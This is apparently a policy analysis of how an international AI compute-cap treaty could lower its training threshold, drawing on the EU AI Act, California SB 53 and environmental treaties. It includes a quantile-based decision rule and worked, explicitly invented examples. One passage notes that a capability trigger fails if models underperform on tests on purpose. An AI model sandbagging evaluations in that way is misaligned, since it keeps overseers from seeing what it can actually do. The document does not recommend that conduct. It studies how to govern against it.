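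The Commission has considered changing the threshold but so far hasn't done so. The MLex article *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), based on an internal Commission note, listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one.

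The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the duties for general-purpose models continued as planned, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The scientific panel met in November to plan its work on evaluations and several kinds of risk, but the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* doesn't list the compute threshold among the topics. By late that month, the Commission appears to have published neither an amendment nor a formal proposal for one. Under a duty to act "when necessary", the threshold has therefore stayed where legislators set it in 2023, even though much of the pressure was for a looser rule.

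### California's annual review

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers that release such a model must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses and any restrictions, and must report serious incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish summaries of their risk assessments. Like the EU threshold, the 10^26 threshold triggers duties and does not prohibit training.

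The review clause in AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is more specific about timing than the European one. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend to the state legislature whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The legislature would have to make any changes to the law.

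The department must take into account similar thresholds elsewhere and the views of academics, companies and others. It must also consider how easily developers can tell in advance whether the law will cover them, how simple the definition is and whether outsiders can verify it. The clause sets no standard of proof and doesn't mention algorithmic efficiency, though the department could consider it under the heading of technological developments.

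The review is meant to keep the definition focused on the most advanced models. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains the clause as a response to "scope creep", since more and more developers could cross a fixed threshold. But the legislature also recognised, in the findings that open the law, that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that this may require further legislation. The annual review doesn't address that risk, so even a punctual and competent review could recommend a higher threshold while smaller models were becoming more dangerous. The clause has no track record yet, since the first report isn't due until January 2027.

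### Expert panels under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Article 6 requires governments to assess the limits at least every four years, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, they convene panels of experts, which must report within a year. Under Article 2(9), governments may then adjust the limits for chemicals the treaty already covers, and these adjustments bind every member without further ratification.

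Neither article sets a standard of proof. The panels describe the uncertainty, and governments decide whether the evidence justifies a change. Scientists on the panels calculate how much chlorine and bromine would remain in the atmosphere under different schedules of cuts, and how far the ozone layer would recover. Other experts report on whether industry has affordable substitutes.

The system tightened the original limits quickly. The 1987 text required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by the late 1990s. In 1989, the scientific assessment found that chlorine in the atmosphere would still at least double over the next century, even if every country complied. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries up to 1996. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most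 of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Outsiders can also check compliance by measuring the air. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Other researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen again. Scientists discovered the violation without access to company or government records, but it took them about five years.

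### The whaling algorithm

The 1946 whaling convention requires that changes to catch limits "be based on scientific findings". In the 1970s, the International Whaling Commission (IWC) tried to calculate limits from each stock's maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch it could replace every year. Scientists often couldn't agree on how fast a stock reproduced, so they couldn't agree on a limit. In 1982 the IWC voted to suspend commercial whaling, and its Scientific Committee began work on a method that would not require agreement about reproduction rates.

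The result was the Revised Management Procedure. At its core is an algorithm that needs only the history of catches and survey estimates of the number of whales, with their margins of error. It uses a simple population model:

P(t+1) = P(t) - C(t) + 1.4184 x μ x P(t) x (1 - (P(t)/P0)^2)

P(t) is the number of whales in year t, C(t) the catch, P0 the number before whaling began and μ a measure of how fast the stock can grow. The algorithm uses all values of μ from 0 to 0.05 and every possible level of depletion D, the current population as a share of P0. It also allows for surveys that consistently count too many or too few whales. Each combination of these values gets more weight the better it fits the survey results.

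For each combination, the algorithm then calculates a catch limit:

limit = 3 x μ x (D - 0.54) x P, or zero if D is 0.54 or less

For example, if 10,000 whales remain and μ is 0.02, the limit is 156 whales a year when D is 0.8 and 36 when D is 0.6. The calculation gives a distribution of possible limits, and the algorithm selects the value at about the 41st percentile, slightly below the median.

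That choice makes the limit stricter as uncertainty grows. In a simplified case, suppose scientists know that there are 10,000 whales and that μ is 0.02, but have to estimate D. If D is exactly 0.7, the limit is 96 whales. If 0.7 is an estimate with a standard error of 0.1, the limit falls to about 82, and with a standard error of 0.2 it falls to about 69. The algorithm also gives surveys much less weight than standard statistics would, roughly as if their margins of error were four times as wide, so one high survey estimate can't raise the limit much.

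Without any survey, the algorithm treats all values of D from 0 to 1 as equally likely. There is then a 54% chance that the correct limit is zero, so the value at the 41st percentile is zero too. Whalers therefore can't catch anything until surveys make it reasonably likely that the stock is healthy. Once eight years have passed without a new survey, the limit shrinks by a fifth of its original value each year until it reaches zero. These rules give a country that wants to hunt whales a reason to pay for regular surveys.

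Five groups of scientists had developed competing procedures, and the Scientific Committee tested them on simulated whale stocks. A computer simulated each stock, gave the procedure survey results with realistic errors but not the stock's true size or growth rate, and applied the resulting catch limits for 100 simulated years. Some stocks began near their original size and others at 30% of it. The tests included surveys that consistently overcounted whales, catch records that showed only half the real catch, epidemics and gradual changes in the environment. These tests allowed the committee to reject a procedure that worked only if its assumptions were correct.

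The tests could not determine how much risk was acceptable, so the IWC had to decide. In 1991 it chose the most cautious setting on offer. In a standard test with a slow-growing, previously unhunted stock, this setting typically left the population at 72% of its original size after 100 years. The 41st percentile follows from that choice and has no scientific significance of its own.

The IWC accepted the procedure in 1994 but has never used it to set a commercial quota. Members wanted to agree on inspection and observers first, and those talks stalled in 2006. Many governments also oppose commercial whaling whatever the state of the stocks. Norway, which objected to the moratorium and isn't bound by it, sets its own quotas with the algorithm. It later switched to a 60% target, which allows larger catches. The simulations are good evidence that the method is robust, but there is no evidence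 of how it would work as an international rule.

### Precaution in the Stockholm Convention

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 restricts or bans toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, build up in living things and travel long distances. Under Article 8, any member government can propose a new chemical, and a committee of government-appointed experts evaluates the proposal in stages, starting with the criteria in Annex D. A chemical counts as persistent, for example, if its half-life is more than two months in water or six months in soil. The committee can also accept other evidence of persistence, so a proposal can proceed without a measured half-life.

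If the chemical passes, the committee prepares a risk profile. The proposal goes forward if the chemical is "likely" to cause significant harm far from its source that warrants global action. Under the treaty, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not prevent the proposal from proceeding" at this stage. The committee then examines costs and alternatives and makes a recommendation. Member governments decide "in a precautionary manner", taking account of any scientific uncertainty.

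The clause prevents opponents from stopping a proposal merely because some doubt remains, but the committee must still find that serious harm is likely. The treaty began with 12 chemicals and now covers more than 30, so uncertainty hasn't stopped it from expanding. Listing a chemical can still take years, however. The pesticide endosulfan took four years from proposal to listing (2007 to 2011). Short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, took eleven (2006 to 2017), mainly because the committee spent years disagreeing about whether the evidence justified global action.

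### What a compute treaty could adopt

Outsiders can observe most of what the environmental treaties need to know, and it changes slowly. Algorithmic efficiency is different on both counts.

| Regime | Main evidence | Who can collect it | How fast the measured quantity changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Gases in the air | Any research group with suitable instruments | Over decades |
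| Whaling algorithm | Sightings from ships and aircraft | Any government that can pay for a survey | Usually a few per cent a year |
| Stockholm Convention | Traces in water, soil, animals and people | Independent laboratories | Over months to decades |
| Compute cap | Training compute and test results | Mostly the developers | Perhaps threefold or more a year |

Compute limits cannot follow the timetables of these regimes because algorithmic efficiency changes too quickly. A whale population growing by 5% a year is 1.28 times as large after five years. If efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by that factor in less than three months. Over the four years between ozone assessments, it would fall by a factor of 81. Governments must receive proposed ozone adjustments six months before they vote, and an adjustment normally takes effect six months after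 the official notice. During those twelve months, the compute needed would fall by a factor of three.

The division of work under the Montreal Protocol would suit a compute treaty. Experts would report on a fixed schedule how far the compute needed for a given capability had fallen, and governments would decide how much risk to accept. But the ozone panels can also estimate the harm each limit would prevent. AI experts could estimate which existing models someone could reproduce under a given cap, but not how much a lower cap would reduce the risk from superintelligence, because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence needs.

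A treaty body could follow the whaling procedure and test a rule in simulations before governments depend on it. Suppose the proposed rule divides the cap once a year by the efficiency gain of the previous twelve months. If efficiency steadily tripled each year, the cap would be three times too high just before each cut. If researchers also discovered something as important as the transformer right after a review, the cap would be almost 22 times too high before the next cut, even using the lower estimate of the transformer's benefit, 7.2-fold. Further tests could include secret methods, false reports and flawed benchmarks. These simulations would be less reliable than those for whales, because biology limits how fast a whale population can grow and nobody knows a comparable limit for algorithms.

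The whaling procedure also offers a way to obtain private data. Because the catch limit falls to zero without new surveys, the people who want to catch whales have to supply the evidence. A compute cap could likewise fall at a preset rate unless developers showed that efficiency had improved more slowly. They would then have a reason to open their records but also to hide their best methods, so inspectors would have to verify what they submitted. The cap also couldn't fall to zero as the catch limit does. Inspectors can see whether a fleet is hunting, but they couldn't tell whether developers were complying with a cap below the enforcement floor, because unmonitored chips would be enough to break it.

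The Stockholm clause on acting without full certainty would be easy to copy, and it would stop a member from citing the wide range of published estimates to block every cut. But listing a chemical is mostly a yes-or-no decision. The treaty body would have to decide how far to lower the compute cap, and the clause would not help it choose between dividing the cap by two and dividing it by six.

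## How much evidence should trigger a cut

Governments can copy procedures from older treaties, but they still have to decide how strong the evidence must be before the treaty body lowers the compute limit. Neither of the drafts with a limit of 10^24 FLOP settles this.

### What the drafts require

Under Miotti's treaty, governments review the Moratorium Threshold one year after the treaty enters into force and at least once a year after that. Article III notes that dangerous systems will take less compute to build as algorithms and prompting techniques improve, and the treaty's summary concludes that both thresholds will have to come down over time. But the treaty doesn't require governments to lower anything after a review, and Article III doesn't list the evidence they should consider.

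The treaty defines an "algorithmic improvement" as an advance that reduces the compute, data, time or cost needed to develop advanced AI, or makes AI more capable. The articles on revising the thresholds don't use the term. If they did, even a tiny gain would qualify, because the definition sets no minimum size.

Article VI sets the only standard of proof, and it applies to ending the moratorium. A future international agency may lift the threshold if it has "compelling evidence" that it can safely build human-level AI and superintelligence. Governments shouldn't apply the same standard to cuts, because waiting for compelling evidence before lowering the threshold lets developers build more capable systems in the meantime, whereas waiting before lifting it keeps dangerous systems from being built.

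Scher and colleagues give their technical body more freedom. Its Director-General proposes ordinary changes "as necessary", and the commentary adds only that the body would adjust the limits "however merited". The Director-General may also change a limit for thirty days "where inaction poses a security risk", without approval from the Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China. The security-risk condition doesn't specify how certain the danger must be, so it could cover anything from a confirmed breakthrough to a rumour.

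The executive summary of *A Narrow Path* sets no standard either.

### Who has to prove what

If the evidence is inconclusive and the treaty has no rule for that case, the existing limit stays. Scher and colleagues reinforce this default by requiring consensus for the Council's decisions, which would let either government block a cut simply by remaining unconvinced.

Other parts of the draft treaty put the burden of proof on developers. Nobody may start a training run above 10^22 FLOP until inspectors approve it. If someone develops AI without authorisation and in violation of the limits, the treaty presumes that they are trying to create superintelligence. Governments that want to end the halt might have to show a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

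The rule for cuts fits poorly with these provisions. An unchanged cap becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve, yet only the governments that want to keep the original level of protection have to prove their case, not those that benefit from the gradual loosening. A treaty could correct this by setting the size of the cut that applies when nobody can show how large the efficiency gain was.

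### Four possible triggers

One option is to cut the cap every year, for example by a factor of three, unless evidence shows that the cut is unnecessary. The cap then keeps falling even if a research ban leaves little published evidence or a government delays the talks. As with the whaling rule, those who want a higher limit have to supply the evidence. But the schedule may be badly wrong. If a strict research ban holds the total efficiency gain to 1.3-fold over three years, three threefold cuts leave the cap about 20 times too low.

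Opponents could correct such a schedule only if the treaty sets a standard of proof they can meet. Suppose the body measures a 1.1-fold gain with the 15 reference runs a year described earlier. The 95% interval would run from about 0.8 to 1.5. That would show that a threefold cut is too deep, but not that no cut is needed. The treaty could therefore let opponents replace the scheduled factor with the upper end of a certified interval, which is 1.5 in this example.

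A more cautious rule is to cut only when several independent estimates agree on a minimum gain. The body would take the lower end of each estimate's interval and divide the cap by the smallest of these values. Governments would find such a cut hard to dispute, and no single study would be enough to trigger one. But the cut would nearly always be too small, and it would shrink as the uncertainty grew. The range that Ho, Denain and colleagues give starts at 1, so including it would rule out any cut. Without it, the lowest figure among the recent studies is about 1.5, which comes from the prices of running open models.

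Independence is also hard to establish, because an error in Epoch AI's compute figures could make the benchmark estimates agree. The body would have to require estimates from different authors using different data.

With a capability trigger, the body can decide to lower the cap without estimating the rate of algorithmic progress. It does so when a model trained with less compute than the cap passes a test for a listed capability, such as carrying out AI research. If a model trained with 4 x 10^23 FLOP passes, the new cap must be below that figure, or about 1.3 x 10^23 FLOP to allow for another year in which efficiency triples. This evidence is easy to explain to governments and concerns the capabilities they fear.

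Scher and colleagues already include something similar. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the technical body can pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. A pause on all runs above a certain size would work like a lower cap. Unlike an emergency change to the cap itself, the pause has no thirty-day limit and stays in force unless a Council member vetoes it.

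A capability trigger takes effect only after somebody has trained a model with the listed capability, which is also why MIRI rejects capability limits. The listed capabilities would therefore have to fall well short of the ones governments fear, so that they serve as early warnings. Even then, the trigger works only for models that developers declare and that don't underperform on purpose.

The remaining option is a provisional emergency cut after a sudden discovery. At the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s can complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about twelve days, so a developer could exploit a new method long before an ordinary review. Weaker evidence can justify an emergency cut because the cut expires. The 30 reference runs described earlier would take about ten days on the same number of chips, so thirty days is enough to test a method if the code and chips are ready.

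False alarms are likely, since many methods that save compute in small tests fail in large runs. A state could also invent a discovery to stop a rival's training run. The draft leaves open whether the Director-General may issue a second thirty-day order on the same evidence, which would matter if the first tests were inconclusive.

Under this draft, lowering the prohibition threshold may also be the wrong response to the discovery of a more efficient method. Runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only approved techniques, so a developer who obeys the rules can't use the new method in them. The greater danger is in runs below 10^22 FLOP, which nobody inspects, and in secret runs. The Director-General's emergency power also covers the 10^22 limit, the permitted size of unmonitored clusters and the definition of banned research. Changing those would address the discovery more directly without affecting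 other developers' approved runs. Miotti's treaty has no list of approved techniques, so there the cap would have to be lowered.

### A rule for unequal errors

A trigger determines when the body lowers the limit, but the body must also decide by how much. If cutting too little does more harm than cutting too much, the body should base the cut on a figure above its central estimate of efficiency gains. A standard result in decision theory shows how far above the estimate that figure should be.

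Let G be the natural logarithm of the true efficiency gain since the last review, and c the logarithm of the factor by which the body divides the cap. Suppose the harm grows in proportion to the error, and an error on the lax side costs k times as much as an equal error on the strict side:

loss = k(G - c) if c is smaller than G

loss = c - G if c is larger than G

Now suppose the body considers a slightly deeper cut. If the true gain is larger than the cut, the change reduces the loss by k units for each unit of extra depth. If the true gain is smaller, the change adds one unit. Cutting deeper is therefore worthwhile as long as k times the probability that G exceeds c is greater than the probability that it doesn't. The two sides balance when

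P(G < c) = k/(k + 1)

If cutting too little is nine times as bad as cutting too much (k = 9), the body should choose a cut deep enough that there is only a 10% chance of the true efficiency gain exceeding it. If both errors are equally bad, k is 1 and the body should base the cut on the median estimate of the gain.

Tadepalli's pooled estimate is a convenient example because it comes with a full probability distribution. The yearly gain in log points has a median of 0.92 and is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.40. Its 95% interval is 0.42 to 2.02 log points. Any quantile is 0.92 x e^(0.40z), where z is the matching value from a standard normal table. For the 90% quantile, z is 1.28, so the yearly gain is 1.54 log points, or about 4.7-fold.

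| k | Quantile | Yearly gain to act on | Cap after one year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.5-fold | 4.0 x 10^23 |
| 3 | 75% | 3.3-fold | 3.0 x 10^23 |
| 9 | 90% | 4.7-fold | 2.1 x 10^23 |
| 19 | 95% | 5.9-fold | 1.7 x 10^23 |
| 99 | 99% | 10-fold | 9.7 x 10^22 |

The rule also shows what other standards of proof assume about harm. If the body acts only on the lower end of a 95% interval, it uses the 2.5% quantile, which corresponds to a k of 1/39, and so treats cutting too much as 39 times as bad as cutting too little. "Only cut by what we can prove" is therefore not a neutral scientific standard, because it includes this judgment about harm. A government may agree with the judgment, but it should have to defend it openly.

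### Adding the estimates of catch-up progress

Tadepalli's pool leaves out all estimates of catch-up progress, such as MIRI's estimate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The table combines the two distributions, treating MIRI's as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The weight is the probability the body assigns to MIRI's distribution being correct.

| Weight on MIRI's estimate | Median yearly gain | 90% quantile | Cap after one year with k = 9 (FLOP) |
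|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5-fold | 4.7-fold | 2.1 x 10^23 |
| 10% | 2.6-fold | 7-fold | 1.4 x 10^23 |
| 25% | 2.8-fold | 32-fold | 3.1 x 10^22 |
| 50% | 3.8-fold | 91-fold | 1.1 x 10^22 |

Giving MIRI's estimate a quarter of the weight hardly moves the median but lowers the cap by a factor of about seven, because the top tenth of the combined distribution then comes almost entirely from MIRI's. With Tadepalli's distribution alone, raising k from 9 to 99 lowers the cap by a factor of only about two. The choice of studies can therefore matter more than how governments weigh the two kinds of error.

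The cap also depends on how the body combines the estimates. With a quarter of the weight on MIRI's estimate, averaging the rates and uncertainties, as Tadepalli does, gives a 90% quantile of about 15-fold and a cap of 6.6 x 10^22 FLOP. That cap is twice as high as the one from mixing the distributions. Mixing is the better method if the body doesn't know which study to believe.

A weight of one quarter may be too high for an estimate with several likely upward biases, but a weight of zero is also hard to defend, because Tadepalli's training estimates leave out post-training. The body should choose the studies, their weights and the method for combining them before it sees the year's results. Otherwise each government will argue for whichever choice produces the cap it wants.

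### What wrong cuts cost

The rule needs a value for k, and nobody has measured one. MIRI describes the trade-off only in words, saying that a limit that is too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table" and one that is too high would be very dangerous.

A needless cut would cause a real but limited loss. People could keep using existing models, so they would lose only the new models that developers could have trained between the right cap and the actual one. MIRI estimates that a run at 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so a run between 2.1 x 10^23 and 4.0 x 10^23 FLOP would cost roughly $200,000 to $400,000. A needlessly low cap would therefore affect universities and small companies as well as large companies. Scher and colleagues' proposal reduces the loss by allowing exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the prohibition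 threshold.

Needless cuts also weaken compliance, because they bring the cap closer to the amount of compute that unmonitored hardware can supply. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could exceed a cap of 4.0 x 10^23 FLOP in about 290 days, and a cap of 2.1 x 10^23 FLOP in about 160 days. Most of the burden of these cuts would fall on honest developers.

Lost trust may be the most serious harm because it can end the treaty. A state can leave Miotti's treaty on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A government that has seen the treaty body cut limits too deeply on weak evidence would find it easier to justify leaving, and other governments might follow.

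An unnecessary cut can also increase the risk of catastrophe, because it may lead a major power to withdraw. This lowers k, the ratio of the harm from a cap that is too high to the harm from one that is too low. Suppose that leaving the cap at twice the right level for a year adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose also that setting it at half the right level adds one point to the chance that a major power withdraws, and that one withdrawal in ten leads to a catastrophe. The unnecessary cut then adds 0.1 points to the chance of a catastrophe, and k is 9 if we ignore the value of the lost uses of compute. If the cut instead adds five points to the chance of withdrawal, k falls to 1.8, and the body should cut the cap 2.9-fold instead of 4.7-fold. These figures are invented, but they show why even a government concerned only with safety needs to avoid cuts that the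 evidence doesn't support.

Late cuts are worse mainly because governments may be unable to undo the result. Scher and colleagues point out that if someone trains a model that can cause a catastrophe when run, governments must control its use as well as new training. Their draft doesn't attempt to control the use of such models.

Most delays would not go that far. At first, permitted runs would gain only capabilities that larger, older models already have. Under a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP, they would match today's largest runs only after a 100-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. The chance of that within three years is about 10% under Tadepalli's distribution. Under MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress, the chance is about 19% within one year and 79% within three. The loss therefore probably grows more slowly than the rule assumes for small errors and much faster for large ones.

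Fast progress also makes errors more dangerous. In Tadepalli's simulations, AI progress became self-accelerating in 85% of the cases with the fastest fifth of efficiency rates and in none of those with the slowest fifth. If the model is roughly right, the years when the body cuts too little are also those when AI progress is most likely to speed up further. This supports a higher k, although the model assumes a fixed supply of chips and leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments.

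### Objections

Critics of precaution object that it never gives a reason to stop lowering the cap. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence needs, so every cap might be too high. A commenter on MIRI's post thought it possible that 10^20 FLOP would be enough, which one H100 can perform in about 27 hours at full speed. If the possibility of danger is enough to justify a cut, the cap should already be below that level.

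The quantile rule gives a definite cap only because it assumes that harm grows with the logarithm of the error. If harm grew in proportion to the excess compute, Tadepalli's distribution would give an infinite expected loss at every cap, because the probability of very high rates of efficiency gain doesn't fall fast enough. Comparing expected losses then couldn't identify a best cut. In reality, harm must level off somewhere because a catastrophe can't get worse without limit, but the calculation shows that appealing to the worst case isn't enough to determine how large a cut should be.

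A treaty body can tie its cuts to a fixed reference level of capability. MIRI recommends keeping new models below the pre-treaty frontier as a precaution, because it hopes that the dangerous level is higher. The body would then need to cut only enough to offset the progress measured since that date, and wouldn't have to keep cutting because of what might be possible with 10^20 FLOP. The commenter similarly concluded that governments should design a plan that doesn't depend on enforcing a limit that low. Once a cap is too low to enforce, restrictions on research or on unmonitored chips are likely to do more than another cut.

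Another objection is that governments and companies will manipulate whatever the body measures, and they could do this under every trigger. Developers could hold back their best methods to defeat a scheduled cut, or pay for a study with a low estimate to prevent agreement. They would have an incentive to make models fail under the capability trigger, and rivals would have an incentive to report false discoveries under the emergency power. Reference runs and secret tests would limit the manipulation.

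Developers also benefit from some honest disclosure under the quantile rule. Suppose better records reduce the spread of Tadepalli's distribution from 0.40 to 0.20 without changing its median. With k at 9, the yearly cut shrinks from 4.7-fold to 3.3-fold, and the cap after one year is 3.0 x 10^23 FLOP instead of 2.1 x 10^23. Developers would be allowed over 40% more compute because the estimate is more precise. They would gain even more by making it falsely low, so inspectors would still have to verify the records.

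The most fundamental objection is that compute is too poor a proxy for danger to justify compute limits at all. Scher and colleagues refer readers to a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Sara Hooker on whether FLOP thresholds are appropriate. *The Limits of Thresholds*, published by Cohere, the AI company where Hooker then worked, notes that a model's capabilities also depend on its data, architecture and later optimisation, and that its risks also depend on what the data contain, where people deploy the model and how much work its developers put into safety.

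The dependence on data and architecture is a reason to revise a treaty cap, and the triggers exist for that purpose. Deployment matters a great deal for ordinary harms, such as those from a biased hiring tool, but it matters less if the concern is a system that nobody could control wherever it was deployed. Readers who don't share that concern will find the objection much stronger, but they also have little reason to support the treaty.

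Gains from reasoning at the time of use are harder to address by lowering the training cap. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that larger pre-training runs may be reaching their limits, and that companies' shift to reasoning threatens rules based on pre-training scale. If a new reasoning technique lets models that are already public pass a test for a listed capability, a lower cap would restrict training without keeping that capability out of reach. The body should therefore check whether older models can pass the same test with the same technique before it makes a cut.

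*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) accepts that compute doesn't track every risk. Compute is still the most practical measure to use before training begins, because developers can estimate it in advance, which they can't do with capability test results. But governments don't have to rely on compute alone. Miotti's treaty also prohibits human-level AI at any amount of compute, and lets states add national rules based on benchmark scores or dangerous capabilities. The case for adding a capability trigger to the rule that sets the yearly cut gets stronger as the link between compute and danger weakens.

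### One evidence file, four outcomes

An invented example shows how much the choice of trigger matters. A treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP and no list of approved techniques has been in force for a year. The treaty body has this evidence:

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| The body's reference runs | 1.8-fold gain (95% interval 1.3 to 2.5) |
| An outside study of models from non-member states | 4-fold gain (1.5 to 11) |
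| Developers' certified comparisons | 1.4-fold gain (1.1 to 1.8) |
| Best declared model, trained with 6 x 10^23 FLOP | 74% on the test for a listed capability; the pass mark is 80% |
| A method that inspectors have just seized from a secret group | Fivefold saving in runs of 10^20 FLOP, untested in larger runs |

The scheduled cut is threefold unless every accepted estimate rules out a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency. The reference runs and the developers' comparisons rule it out, but the outside study doesn't, so the cap falls to 3.3 x 10^23 FLOP.

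The agreement trigger requires the lower end of each of the three intervals to be at least 1.25. The developers' lower end of 1.1 blocks the cut, although developers have the clearest interest in a low estimate. If the body had excluded their comparisons, it would have cut the cap by a factor of 1.3, to 7.7 x 10^23.

The capability trigger leaves the cap unchanged because no model has passed the test. If scores rise ten points with each tenfold increase in compute, a model trained at the cap with the best declared recipe would score about 76% and still fail. A model trained at the cap with the seized method would score about 83% and pass if the fivefold saving held at that size, but the trigger would lower the cap only after somebody had trained that model.

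Under the emergency rule, the Director-General cuts the cap to one fifth, or 2 x 10^23 FLOP, for thirty days while the body tests the method.

Assuming the 1.8-fold gain from the reference runs is accurate, the right cap is 5.6 x 10^23 FLOP if the seized method fails in large runs, and 1.1 x 10^23 FLOP if it works, because the two gains then multiply to ninefold.

| Trigger | New cap (FLOP) | If the method fails in large runs | If the method works |
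|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled cut | 3.3 x 10^23 | 1.7 times too low | 3 times too high |
| Agreement on a minimum | 10^24 | 1.8 times too high | 9 times too high |
| Listed capability | 10^24 | 1.8 times too high | 9 times too high |
| Emergency cut | 2 x 10^23 for thirty days | 2.8 times too low | 1.8 times too high |

With k at 9, the scheduled cut does better than no cut whether or not the method works. The emergency cut does better than the scheduled one if the method's chance of working in large runs is above 1/(k + 1), or 10%. A fivefold saving in small runs is weak evidence that the method works in large ones, but it could easily justify a probability above 10%. The same evidence would not justify a permanent cut of the same size.

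The burden of proof determines whether the emergency cut stays in force after the thirty days. Under Scher and colleagues' proposed rule, either the United States or China could restore the limit of 10^24 FLOP by refusing to approve the cut, even if tests had confirmed the saving. A treaty could instead keep the cut in force until tests showed that the method fails in larger runs, and set a fixed deadline for the body to complete those tests.
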